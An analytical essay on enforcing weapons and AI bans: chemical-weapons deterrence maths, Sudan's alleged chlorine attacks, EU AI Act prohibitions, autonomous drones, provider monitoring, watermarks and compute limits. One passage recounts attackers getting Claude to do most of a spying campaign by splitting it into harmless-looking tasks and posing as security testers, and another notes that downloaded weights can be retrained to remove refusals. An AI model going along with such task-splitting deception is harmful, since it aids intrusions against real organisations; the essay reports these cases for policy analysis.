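In the foreword to Trapp and Tang's *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021), Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW until 2018, argues that people who intend to use chemical weapons would hold back if they were certain to be identified and punished. A simple formula can express a weaker version of this idea, in which punishment is only possible:

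Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of consequence × size of penalty

Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders detect open use 95 per cent of the time, identify the attacker in 80 per cent of those cases and punish 20 per cent of the attackers they identify. The expected penalty is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.152, or about 15 per cent of the full penalty.

Suppose a hidden stockpile has a 30 per cent chance of being detected, its owner is obvious in 95 per cent of detected cases, and punishment follows in half of those. The chance of punishment is therefore 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.1425. Outsiders are more than three times as likely to detect the attack as the stockpile, yet the attacker can expect almost the same penalty as the stockpile's owner.

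Doubling any one of the chances doubles the expected penalty, so the most important chance is the one that can increase by the largest multiple. The next table shows how the expected penalty changes if one chance becomes certain and the others stay the same.

| Change | Open use | Hidden stockpiling |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.152 | 0.1425 |
| Detection is certain | 0.16 | 0.475 |
| Attribution is certain | 0.19 | 0.15 |
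| Consequence is certain | 0.76 | 0.285 |

Better detection would add almost nothing to the expected penalty for open use, while certain punishment would raise it fivefold. Detection matters most for hidden stockpiling. A government should therefore work mainly on making punishment more likely if it wants to deter attacks, and on detection if it worries about secret arsenals.

The near tie between the two totals means very little because it depends on the invented figures. If the chance of punishment for open use fell from 20 per cent to 18, hidden stockpiling would carry the higher expected penalty. The 50 per cent chance of punishment for stockpiling may also be too high. The OPCW's members penalised Syria only after investigators had blamed it for attacks, and Russia faced no separate penalty for failing to declare its Novichoks. If the chance of punishment were 20 per cent in both cases,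 the expected penalty for stockpiling would drop to 0.057, and open use would be much the riskier choice. The claim that bans hold better on visible stages therefore depends on whether punishment is at least as likely for a visible breach as for a hidden one.

The formula also leaves out what the violator gains. An attack that helps to capture a town may be worth a modest penalty, and CSIS argues that Assad's government gained more from using the weapons than it lost in the air strikes on Syria. It adds that small attacks are especially hard to deter, because their benefits accumulate while other governments respond only to the latest attack. In Salisbury, the attackers' superiors may even have welcomed some of the publicity.

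Delay also makes a penalty weaker as a deterrent. The attack at Kafr Zeita took nine years to attribute. If a ruler gives a penalty 10 per cent less weight for each year of delay, one that arrives after nine years has about 39 per cent of its original weight. A stockpile, by contrast, is more likely to be discovered the longer it is kept. A 5 per cent chance of detection each year gives a chance of about 64 per cent over twenty years.

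Perhaps the most serious omission is the risk of punishing an innocent state. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile by the end of 1991, but it remained under sanctions and a coalition invaded it in 2003. A government that expects punishment whether or not it complies has little reason to comply, because deterrence depends on the difference between the penalty it expects if guilty and the penalty it expects if innocent. If an innocent state faced an expected penalty of 0.05, the incentive to give up a hidden stockpile would fall from 0.1425 to 0.0925. Lowering the standard of proof would catch more violators, but it could also weaken this incentive.

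### Other reasons for restraint

Governments may refrain from using gas because they fear punishment by other countries, but they may also think it has little military value, fear retaliation in kind, or regard it as morally unacceptable. A ban can therefore appear to hold when governments have little wish to break it.

Gas is often a poor weapon against a modern army. Allison and Herzog (2019) explain in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* that it works best on people who are crowded together, unable to move and unprotected. Modern soldiers spread out, travel in vehicles and carry masks, and the wind can blow the gas back over the attackers. Germany also had practical reasons not to use gas in the Second World War. Legro (2000) points out in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began. Germany's early victories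 with ordinary weapons made gas seem less necessary, and raw materials ran short.

Fear of retaliation also influenced the German armed forces, according to Legro. Allison and Herzog quote the commanding general of Germany's chemical troops, who recalled that the Allies controlled the air by the time of the Normandy landings in 1944. He wrote that starting gas warfare then "might have had incalculable consequences for our homeland". He also mentioned moral and political considerations, so this decision had several causes.

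The political scientist Richard Price gives more weight to the moral taboo. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* explains his view that people came to treat the ban as its own justification and no longer needed a humanitarian argument for it. A post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva traces part of the taboo to older rules against poison, a weapon people associated with spies and assassins. Poison allowed the weak to threaten the powerful, so rulers had a selfish reason to condemn it.

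Governments that use gas usually deny it, which suggests that they expect others to disapprove. But a government that feels no shame would also deny an attack to avoid sanctions. According to a summary in War on the Rocks, Chris Quillen thinks that Arab governments used chemical weapons only as a last resort, after conventional forces had failed, and that this shows the strength of the taboo. But they would have done the same if they thought conventional weapons worked better. IGCC's *What Americans Really Believe About Chemical Weapons* also warns that public condemnation is not a reliable measure of private belief.

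In 2019 Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar tested statistically whether norms or deterrence better explained why countries with chemical weapons did not use them. They examined wars between states in the twentieth century, treating each country's conduct towards each enemy in each year as a separate observation, and concluded that norms were the better explanation.

Kovačević and his colleagues reported 222 cases of chemical weapons use between 1900 and 2000, but Allison and Herzog found that 222 was the number of pairs of warring countries in the dataset. The dataset also ended in 1990, so it left out the Gulf War. Only 29 pairs met the study's threshold for a confirmed violation, and six of those involved biological or other banned weapons. The remaining 23 came from just four conflicts: the First World War, Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, Japan's war in China and the Iran-Iraq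 War.

Eighteen of the 23 were from the First World War, and only two, Iraq against Iran and Iran against Iraq, came after the Second. Iran's use is doubtful, since Nonproliferation E-Learning's *The History of Chemical Warfare* reports that Iran is not believed to have used chemical weapons.

The critics have the stronger argument. Most of the cases come from one war before the Geneva Protocol, so almost anything that developed afterwards will seem to explain the decline. Treaties became stronger after 1918, but armies also acquired better masks and more vehicles. Allison and Herzog prove only that these data cannot separate the effect of norms from that of military usefulness, not that norms had no effect. They suggest detailed studies of individual decisions, such as Germany's before the Normandy landings.

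They also compiled their own list of the first confirmed use by each side in each conflict from 1900 to 2019, which shows that chemical weapons have remained common against rebels and civilians within countries long after they became rare in wars between states. All three explanations can account for this. Civilians in a besieged town have no masks and cannot move away, they cannot retaliate with gas, and their own government may already have abandoned any moral restraint towards them.

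The restraint in Europe during the Second World War is therefore weak evidence that treaties work best on visible acts. The CWC has also removed an older reason for restraint, because members may not keep chemical weapons for retaliation. If someone attacks them with gas, they have to respond with conventional weapons or rely on other governments to penalize the attacker.

### Sudan: reported attacks without access

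Sudan shows that visibility may achieve little when investigators cannot reach the site. The country's army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. In October 2025 the broadcaster France 24 reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine in September 2024 on the Garri military base and the Al-Jaili oil refinery, two RSF-held sites north of Khartoum. Sudan denies using chemical weapons.

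The United States had already officially determined, on 24 April 2025, that Sudan's government had used chemical or biological weapons (US State Department, 2025). A month later it announced limits on exports and government credit (Reuters, *US to impose sanctions on Sudan after finding government used chemical weapons*, 2025). In June 2026 it imposed further sanctions because Sudan had not met the conditions in American law for avoiding them (Baker McKenzie, *Additional Sanctions on Sudan*). In July it told the OPCW's Executive Council that Sudan had "remained in non-compliance in 2025" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*).

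The penalty therefore came before any independent body had confirmed an attack. If the American intelligence is right, the victims did not have to wait several years for some response. But other governments have no independent finding to check the intelligence against, and the errors over Iraq in 2003 are a good reason to want one.

The public evidence grew in September 2026. Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) revealed a report by former OPCW officials, who had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), two of the witnesses, interviewed separately, said that a military aircraft had flown over the Al-Jaili refinery shortly before the incident. They described barrel-like objects, strange smells and changes in the vegetation, and said that about 20 workers had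 developed breathing problems.

The former officials considered the accounts credible and consistent, and two of them told Euronews that chlorine might have been involved. But their report did not identify the substance or conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon. That caution was sensible, because an attack on an oil refinery could release other harmful gases, and chlorine disappears quickly.

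The same month, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* reported on leaked documents about production. The *Post* described an alleged stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, two sites for making and testing them, and chlorine shipments originally meant for civilian use. According to *Sudan Military Faces Scrutiny Over Chlorine Bombs* (2026), the documents seen by the *Times* suggested that the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, had direct knowledge of the programme. They also described an apparent attempt to erase evidence after the United States discovered the programme. The army called the allegations baseless and threatened to sue the *Times*.

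The *Post* consulted more than two dozen intelligence officials, inspectors and human rights experts, who found the material credible but said that proof would require access to sites and witnesses. The documents came from Middle Eastern security officials, who may have wanted to damage the army, since governments in the region support different sides in the war. This does not make the documents false, but it is another reason to check them on the ground.

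The OPCW has not been able to do that. In March 2026 its Director-General told the Executive Council that his staff could not take further action on Sudan without a sufficiently substantiated request, and that he had received none (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Even the United States, which says it knows that Sudan broke the treaty, had not asked for a challenge inspection by then.

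Sudan has preferred to investigate the allegations itself. In March 2026 the UK government called on Sudan to release its findings without further delay. In November Sudan's delegation told the OPCW's annual conference that a national committee had begun to verify the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). At the same conference, members approved a list of African countries to sit on the Executive Council from May 2027, and Sudan was not on it. allAfrica's report calls this a diplomatic setback, but Rwanda lost its seat too, so ordinary rotation may explain at least part of it.

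Some of the evidence may still exist. The former OPCW officials suggested looking for the refinery clinic's medical records, which could show the workers' injuries and when their symptoms began. The Sudanese army, which is accused of the attack, recaptured the refinery in January 2025, so investigators would now need its cooperation.

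## Bans on using AI for certain purposes: which breaches leave evidence

A use-based AI prohibition bans applying an AI system to a given purpose, whoever built the system and however they trained it. Like the Geneva Protocol, it does not restrict production. Traces of sarin show that someone used a banned substance, but AI prohibitions often ban a way of making a decision, which leaves no such traces. A whole street may see a drone strike without anyone knowing whether a person or a program chose the target, so seeing the harm is not enough to detect a breach.

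### The main bans in late 2026

The most detailed list is in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. Its original eight prohibitions, in the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in such ways;
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did;
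- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation; and
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions for missing people, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes.

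Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Large companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

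Most of these bans apply to selling a system as well as using it, so an authority can act against an app before it harms anyone. They do not prohibit building the system. The Act also exempts military and national security purposes, which excludes much covert surveillance.

Article 5 has little enforcement history. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 member states were on the official list. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the law's first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI laboratories, not a banned use. In November, member states were still comparing their experience of the prohibited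 practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the bans deter anyone.

Outside Europe there are mostly appeals and political statements. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The text names no banned uses, but SpaceDaily lists examples from its organisers: giving AI command of nuclear arsenals or lethal autonomous weapons, and using it for mass surveillance, social scoring, cyberattacks or impersonating people. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* separates these uses from dangerous behaviour by AI systems themselves, such as copying themselves without human involvement.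 By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections or any other way to check compliance.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly said that the CCW offered "the clearest path available" towards binding rules, according to Fortune (2026). Halfway through the CCW's review conference that November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

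But the conference works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. The treaty's 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). In the OPCW, by contrast, a majority can outvote Russia, as it did over Syria in 2018.

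### Who would notice a breach

The uses in the table differ in whether anyone outside would notice the harm and whether they could tell that AI was involved.

| Use | What outsiders notice | What shows that AI was involved | Who holds the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | The image, once someone shares it | The image itself, often, or the app | The app's provider and the user |
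| Social scoring | A refused loan, job or benefit | Records of how the decision was made | The organisation that decided |
| Emotion recognition at work | Perhaps a camera or a notice to staff | Contracts and software | The employer and the supplier |
| Live facial recognition | Cameras | Records of searches and matches | The police |
| Influence campaign | Posts and fake accounts | Usually little in the posts themselves | The model's provider or the operator |
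| Autonomous strike | The explosion and victims | Software and mission logs | The armed force |
| AI control of nuclear weapons | Nothing, unless something goes wrong | Command procedures and software | The nuclear state |

Sexual deepfakes are the closest of these to a gas attack, because there is a victim and an image to examine. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X, the social network, after sexualised images of real people made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, an older EU law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Many of the images were public replies to users' requests, so anyone could see what the tool had made and which account had asked for it. A deepfake kept on a private phone is much harder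 to find, and its victim may never learn of it.

Victims of social scoring usually know they have been harmed, but not why. A person who loses a housing benefit cannot tell from the letter whether a clerk applied an ordinary rule or software marked them down for unrelated behaviour. A complaint is still useful because it gives an authority a reason to demand the records.

Article 5 creates evidence of police use of live facial recognition that would not otherwise exist. The police need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use, or must request it within 24 hours in an emergency. They must also notify two regulators, and the Commission publishes yearly totals. Like declarations of chemical weapons, these records rely on self-reporting, and officers who break the rules are unlikely to report it. In March 2025 Hungary changed its law so that police could use facial recognition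 to identify people at banned Pride marches. Article 5 bans only live use, but cameras at a march look the same whether software matches faces at once or officers search the recordings the next day.

Official figures on harm from AI are also skewed towards what people can see. The European Commission's first review of the prohibited practices, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), used an OECD database that listed 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025, most of them from media coverage. The Commission acknowledged that such databases are incomplete and that their summaries are often too short to classify an incident under the Act. Such a database will probably include a deepfake of a celebrity but miss an employer's secret emotion-tracking software. A low count for a hidden practice is therefore poor evidence that the practice is rare.

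### A strike by a weapon that may have chosen its own target

The best-known suspected case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked retreating troops in 2020 with drones, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made model that explodes on its target. The panel said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in that battle or killed anybody. The manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack. Many news reports nevertheless described the incident as the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people.

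Investigators who reached a similar site the next morning could usually identify the type of drone from fragments of the frame, motor and warhead, and serial numbers might lead them to a supplier. A camera and a powerful processor would show that the drone might have been able to recognise targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published details of a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could find and select targets on its own using a small commercial computer designed for AI. Ukraine is a party to the war, but other specialists can at least examine the parts.

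The hardware shows only what the drone could do. The same processor can help a human pilot keep the camera fixed on a truck for the last few hundred metres, when hills or jamming block the radio signal. Many drones in Ukraine use this kind of guidance after a person has picked the target. Even the lack of a working radio proves little, because the operator may have chosen the target before launch.

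A memory chip that survived the drone's explosion would be useful evidence, because it might hold the list of objects the software was looking for, the flight settings and a record of any commands received. But the chip sits a few centimetres from the explosive charge, and the manufacturer may have encrypted it or designed it to lose its contents when the power fails. Capturing an identical drone would be of limited help, because its owner can change the software between flights.

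Video could show the drone circling, leaving one vehicle and turning towards another, but a skilled pilot can do all of that. Footage from the drone's own camera may show a box drawn around the target, but software draws such boxes for human pilots too. The attacker also decides which clips to publish. Witnesses on the ground can describe the sound and the flight path, but they cannot tell whether there was an operator 20 kilometres away. A captured operator might explain how the unit chose its targets, as the Iraqi pilot did for the UN team in 1986.

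Radio records can help show whether software was steering a drone. If jamming had cut every control signal and the drone still followed a moving vehicle, software must have been steering it. That would not establish who first selected the vehicle.

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose investigators start with a 20 per cent suspicion that the drone chose its own target, or odds of 1 to 4. The crater would look the same either way, so it does not change the odds. They then find an AI processor, which they would expect in 90 per cent of autonomous strikes and 45 per cent of human-directed ones. That doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. A genuine log that shows no human choice of target might be twenty times as likely after an autonomous strike as after a human-directed one, which would raise the odds to 10 to 1, or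 about 91 per cent.

The attacker's ground station would probably hold the log that could settle the matter. It would show who launched the drone, the area and types of target it was allowed to attack, its software version and any human approval. The army under suspicion can withhold, delete or edit that log, or leave a secret mission out of its records, as may have happened at Hama airbase.

As a partial remedy, armies could send a cryptographic fingerprint of each log to an outside body straight after a mission. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. It reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the file would produce a different code. This would expose an edited log, but not one that was false from the start or a mission that the army never logged.

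Under a ban on autonomous attacks, it may be easier to identify the attacker than to detect a breach, whereas the reverse was true of Ghouta and many other chemical attacks. After a drone strike, everyone may know whose drone it was because only one side flies that model, while no outsider can prove that the strike broke the ban.

### What model providers can see

Some AI misuse passes through a company that keeps records. Each request to a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, goes to computers that the provider controls or rents, so the provider can log the request, answer, time, account, payment details and network address. Automated filters flag suspicious requests, and analysts then look for accounts that share equipment or behave alike.

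Anthropic, which makes Claude, described such a case in November 2025. Two months earlier it had noticed suspicious activity and found that it was a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, a few of which the attackers broke into. The attackers had divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that they were testing security for a legitimate firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Victims might have found evidence of a break-in in their own records, but only Anthropic could read the instructions the attackers had given Claude.

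Anthropic also said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state, which China denied. This attribution is harder to assess than the misuse. Accounts can have false names, stolen payment cards and misleading network addresses, so analysts also compare the attackers' methods, targets and equipment with those of earlier campaigns. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details they needed to check its conclusion. A provider also has a commercial interest in such a story, which can make its model look powerful and its security team look vigilant. In the Salisbury case, by comparison, the OPCW could send samples to laboratories independent of the British government.

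OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published regular reports of this kind since 2024. In February 2025 it described accounts that had used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a tool meant to monitor social media for protests against China in Western countries. The tool seemed to run on Llama, a model from Meta that anyone can download. A year later OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a covert campaign against the government's critics. Both operations relied partly on other tools, but investigators could see part of each because the operators also used a hosted model. More careful operators would have avoided using an American company's model for this work.

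The records may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept its abuse-monitoring logs of API requests for up to 30 days, and some business customers could arrange to have none kept. This protects customers' privacy, but investigations can take much longer than 30 days. The OPCW needed more than five years just to confirm the attack on Kafr Zeita. An investigator who starts from a victim's complaint a year later may find nothing unless the provider spotted the misuse quickly and saved the evidence.

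World Economic Forum (2025) argues that a red line improves safety only if complying with it takes real effort, including system-wide monitoring and rigorous testing as well as simple output filters. Such a red line would give providers a reason to keep better records. Providers would also have to read more of what innocent people type, so any duty to keep logs needs limits on what companies store and who can see it.

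None of this works for a model on a private machine. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the provider does not see the requests. The user can delete any logs and retrain the model to remove its refusals. Investigators then need a seized computer, an informant or a leak, much as they did for the Novichok programme. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the two newest bans, suggests that providers who keep control of a system could track and report misuse, but it calls only for corrective steps that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. A provider can quickly change a system it hosts, but it cannot recall copies that users have downloaded.

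Company reports mostly cover misuse of hosted models. If reported misuse falls, the users may have stopped, or they may have moved to models they run themselves.

### Marking what AI produces

Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on marking, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law, as Jarovsky quotes it, requires the marks to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and all the techniques have known weaknesses.

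The simplest technique attaches a signed record of a file's origin. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites remove it from uploads. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

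A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In a text method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses each word to divide the possible next words into two random groups, green and red, and nudges the model towards green. (The software actually works with fragments of words.) Readers notice nothing, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green words. If the groups are equal in size, ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of

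√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

A 200-word text with 140 green words is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen by chance. But if someone rewrites the text and the count falls to 110, it is only 1.4 above, and roughly one ordinary text in twelve would score that high. Short texts are also harder to classify. A 20-word text with 14 green words has the same 70 per cent share, yet ordinary text would reach it about 6 per cent of the time. A detector is therefore of little use on a single short post, although it may work better on hundreds of posts from the same campaign.

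Someone who runs a model privately can switch the watermark off, so a missing mark does not show that a person made the content. Honest providers may mark harmless pictures while the most harmful ones carry no mark. Even a perfect mark shows only that AI made the content. To identify the user, the provider must also put a code in the mark or keep records that link the output to an account. Marks can't help with social scores or drone strikes, which may produce no text or image to examine.

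### What use-based bans can and cannot do

Supporters of use-based bans can point to identifiable victims. A woman whose colleagues have shared a fake nude of her can explain why someone should be punished without relying on a theory about future AI. Victims also give regulators information, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, now has a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This argument is strongest for deepfakes and much weaker for covert manipulation, because people who don't know a system has influenced them won't complain.

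Such bans also interfere little with research. Under the 2026 regulation, the ban on sexual deepfakes should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A provider is at fault if it offers a system for making such deepfakes, or if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. A user is at fault only for deliberately using a system to make them. The rule works much like the CWC's general purpose criterion. However, the ability to cause harm keeps spreading under such bans, and the next person to misuse it may be harder to find.

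Governments may find it easier to agree on how AI may be used than on who may build which systems. The support of 98 states for binding rules on autonomous weapons is some evidence of this, but those states could not overcome Russia's objection. They could negotiate in another forum, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in 1997 and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, so a quick agreement reached this way might not bind the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons.

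One objection to these bans is that they come after the damage. The scandal over Grok's images broke around the start of 2026, and the new prohibition took effect eleven months later. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights group EDRi, says lawmakers nevertheless rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure. Supporters can answer that the ban now covers the sale of apps that make such images, so authorities need not wait for the next victim. That answer works for harms that happen many times on a small scale, but not for AI control of nuclear weapons, where the first visible breach could be a launch.

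Weak attribution is a more serious problem, and better records are only part of the answer. Lawmakers could require police forces, employers and armies to log how a system reached its decisions and punish them for missing logs, which would make hiding a breach an offence in itself. But records can also be missing for innocent reasons, as Iraq's case showed, so a fair rule would treat a missing log as a record-keeping offence but not as proof of an unlawful strike. Courts can enforce such a rule against a company, but a government at war can ignore it unless other states are willing to impose a penalty.

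Critics also say that nobody can define the banned uses well enough. The common definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, could include an old landmine or an air-defence gun set to automatic. A person who approves thirty targets a minute is technically in control but has only about two seconds to consider each one. Clear drafting can settle some of these disputes in advance. The EU's new ban specifies which body parts count, what makes a depiction realistic and when editing an existing picture is allowed. A weapons treaty could set testable limits, such as a minimum time for human review or a ban on targeting people without human approval, though inspectors would again need the logs to check them.

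EDRi points out that companies can still export AI systems that are banned within the EU, a gap that better definitions would not close. A ban on transfers, like the one in the CWC, would give customs officers and company auditors evidence to look for before anyone used the system, at least when the seller openly advertises its purpose.

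## Bans on developing AI systems: what outsiders can see before release

A development-based AI prohibition bans training, building or internally running a given kind of AI system, whatever its owner's purpose. The CWC also bans development and production, but it judges a chemical by its purpose. Most proposals for AI would instead ban systems based on their abilities or the amount of computing used to build them. Inspectors would not have to judge intentions, but they would have to find a system and measure its abilities before the public had used it.

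### What the proposals would ban

The best-known appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. Almost 65,000 people soon signed it, including eight Nobel laureates. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. According to the text quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories want a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no technical limit and does not explain how to check compliance.

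In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill, which has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

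The definition is very broad. It sets a much lower bar than superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet it because they match people across a wide range of tasks. The wording on easy modification would also require an inspector to judge what a model might become after further training.

According to the magazine Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much automation to allow, because engineers at the leading companies already use AI for much of their programming and research.

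Limits on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, are easier to define. The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk and extra duties apply. A ban would make a number like this the legal maximum. Developers have to plan large training runs, so they would usually know beforehand whether one would break the rule.

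In March 2026, Sanders had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. A halt on construction would be even easier to check, because anyone can see a building site. But companies could keep developing models in the data centres they already have.

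### Data centres and chips

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need large buildings, a great deal of electricity and powerful cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile updated on 6 November 2026, follows one such site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was cleared. The researchers judged that a building was operating once its structure was complete and the fans on its cooling towers left coloured smears in satellite images, a sign that the fans were turning. They also noticed parked cars at one building, and they estimated the opening date of another partly from a local government notice. They left out one zone of the site because it lacked the cooling that AI work needs.

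By this method, Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, in August 2026. It drew 170 megawatts and had cost about $6.4 billion. These figures depend on assumptions that cannot be checked from satellite images. Epoch AI had to estimate which Huawei chips were inside, and assumed that chips filled about 76 per cent of the racks because that was the reported rate for the surrounding district. Estimates like these can show that a site is enormous, but they cannot prove that its owner has slightly exceeded a limit.

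Chip production offers a second way to estimate a country's computing power. Epoch AI has studied Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it could produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Such an estimate puts an upper limit on the computing power a country could have in secret sites. Tracking chip components resembles the export controls on chemical ingredients that followed Iraq's attacks on Iran, but has the advantage that very few factories can make the most advanced chips. That advantage may shrink, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

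The size of a site also shows how quickly its owner could break a limit. Horinger can perform at most 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. If the whole site worked on a single training run at 40 per cent of that speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 1.6 × 10^20) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days.

A violator willing to take six months could use a site a tenth of the size, which would draw only about 17 megawatts and be much easier to mistake for an ordinary data centre.

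### What the buildings do not show

The visible evidence is mostly about equipment, as the table shows.

| Step | What outsiders can see | What they usually cannot see | Nearest equivalent under the CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | Construction, cooling, power lines | The exact chips, and who uses them | A declared chemical plant |
| Buying chips | Factory output, exports | Smuggling and resale | Trade in scheduled chemicals |
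| A large training run | Perhaps a pattern of power use | What the run is for | Production in a dual-use plant |
| Later adjustment | Almost nothing | New abilities, missing safeguards | Work in a small laboratory |
| Better methods | Papers, if anyone publishes them | Unpublished gains | Research |
| Internal use | The company's own statements | What the model does, and how well | A secret stockpile |
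| Release | The model's behaviour | Any stronger model the company has kept back | Weapons handed to inspectors |

The same chips can forecast the weather, answer customers' questions or train a banned model. An electricity company might be able to tell training from serving customers, because thousands of chips start and stop together during training, while customers are busier by day. But the owner can smooth out the pattern of power use, and that pattern would not show what the model was learning anyway. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like banks' identity checks on their customers. Such checks would show who had rented the chips, though a customer could still lie about the purpose.

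Chemical inspectors have a similar difficulty with pesticide plants. But a data centre can switch to a banned task in minutes, while a pesticide plant has to change its ingredients, and often its equipment, before it can make a nerve agent.

Adjusting a model after its main training run can take far less computing than the run itself. Suppose the original run used 10^26 operations and the adjustment 1 per cent as many. Horinger could finish the adjustment in a little over four hours, and a site a hundredth of its size could finish it in 18 days. The CWC has a comparable gap for very small plants.

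Better training methods can make a limit on computing obsolete without anyone breaking it. If they halve the computing needed to train a given model each year, then after three years a ceiling of 10^26 operations allows a model that would once have needed 8 × 10^26. A regulator could keep lowering the ceiling, but would not know how far to lower it if the companies kept their best methods secret.

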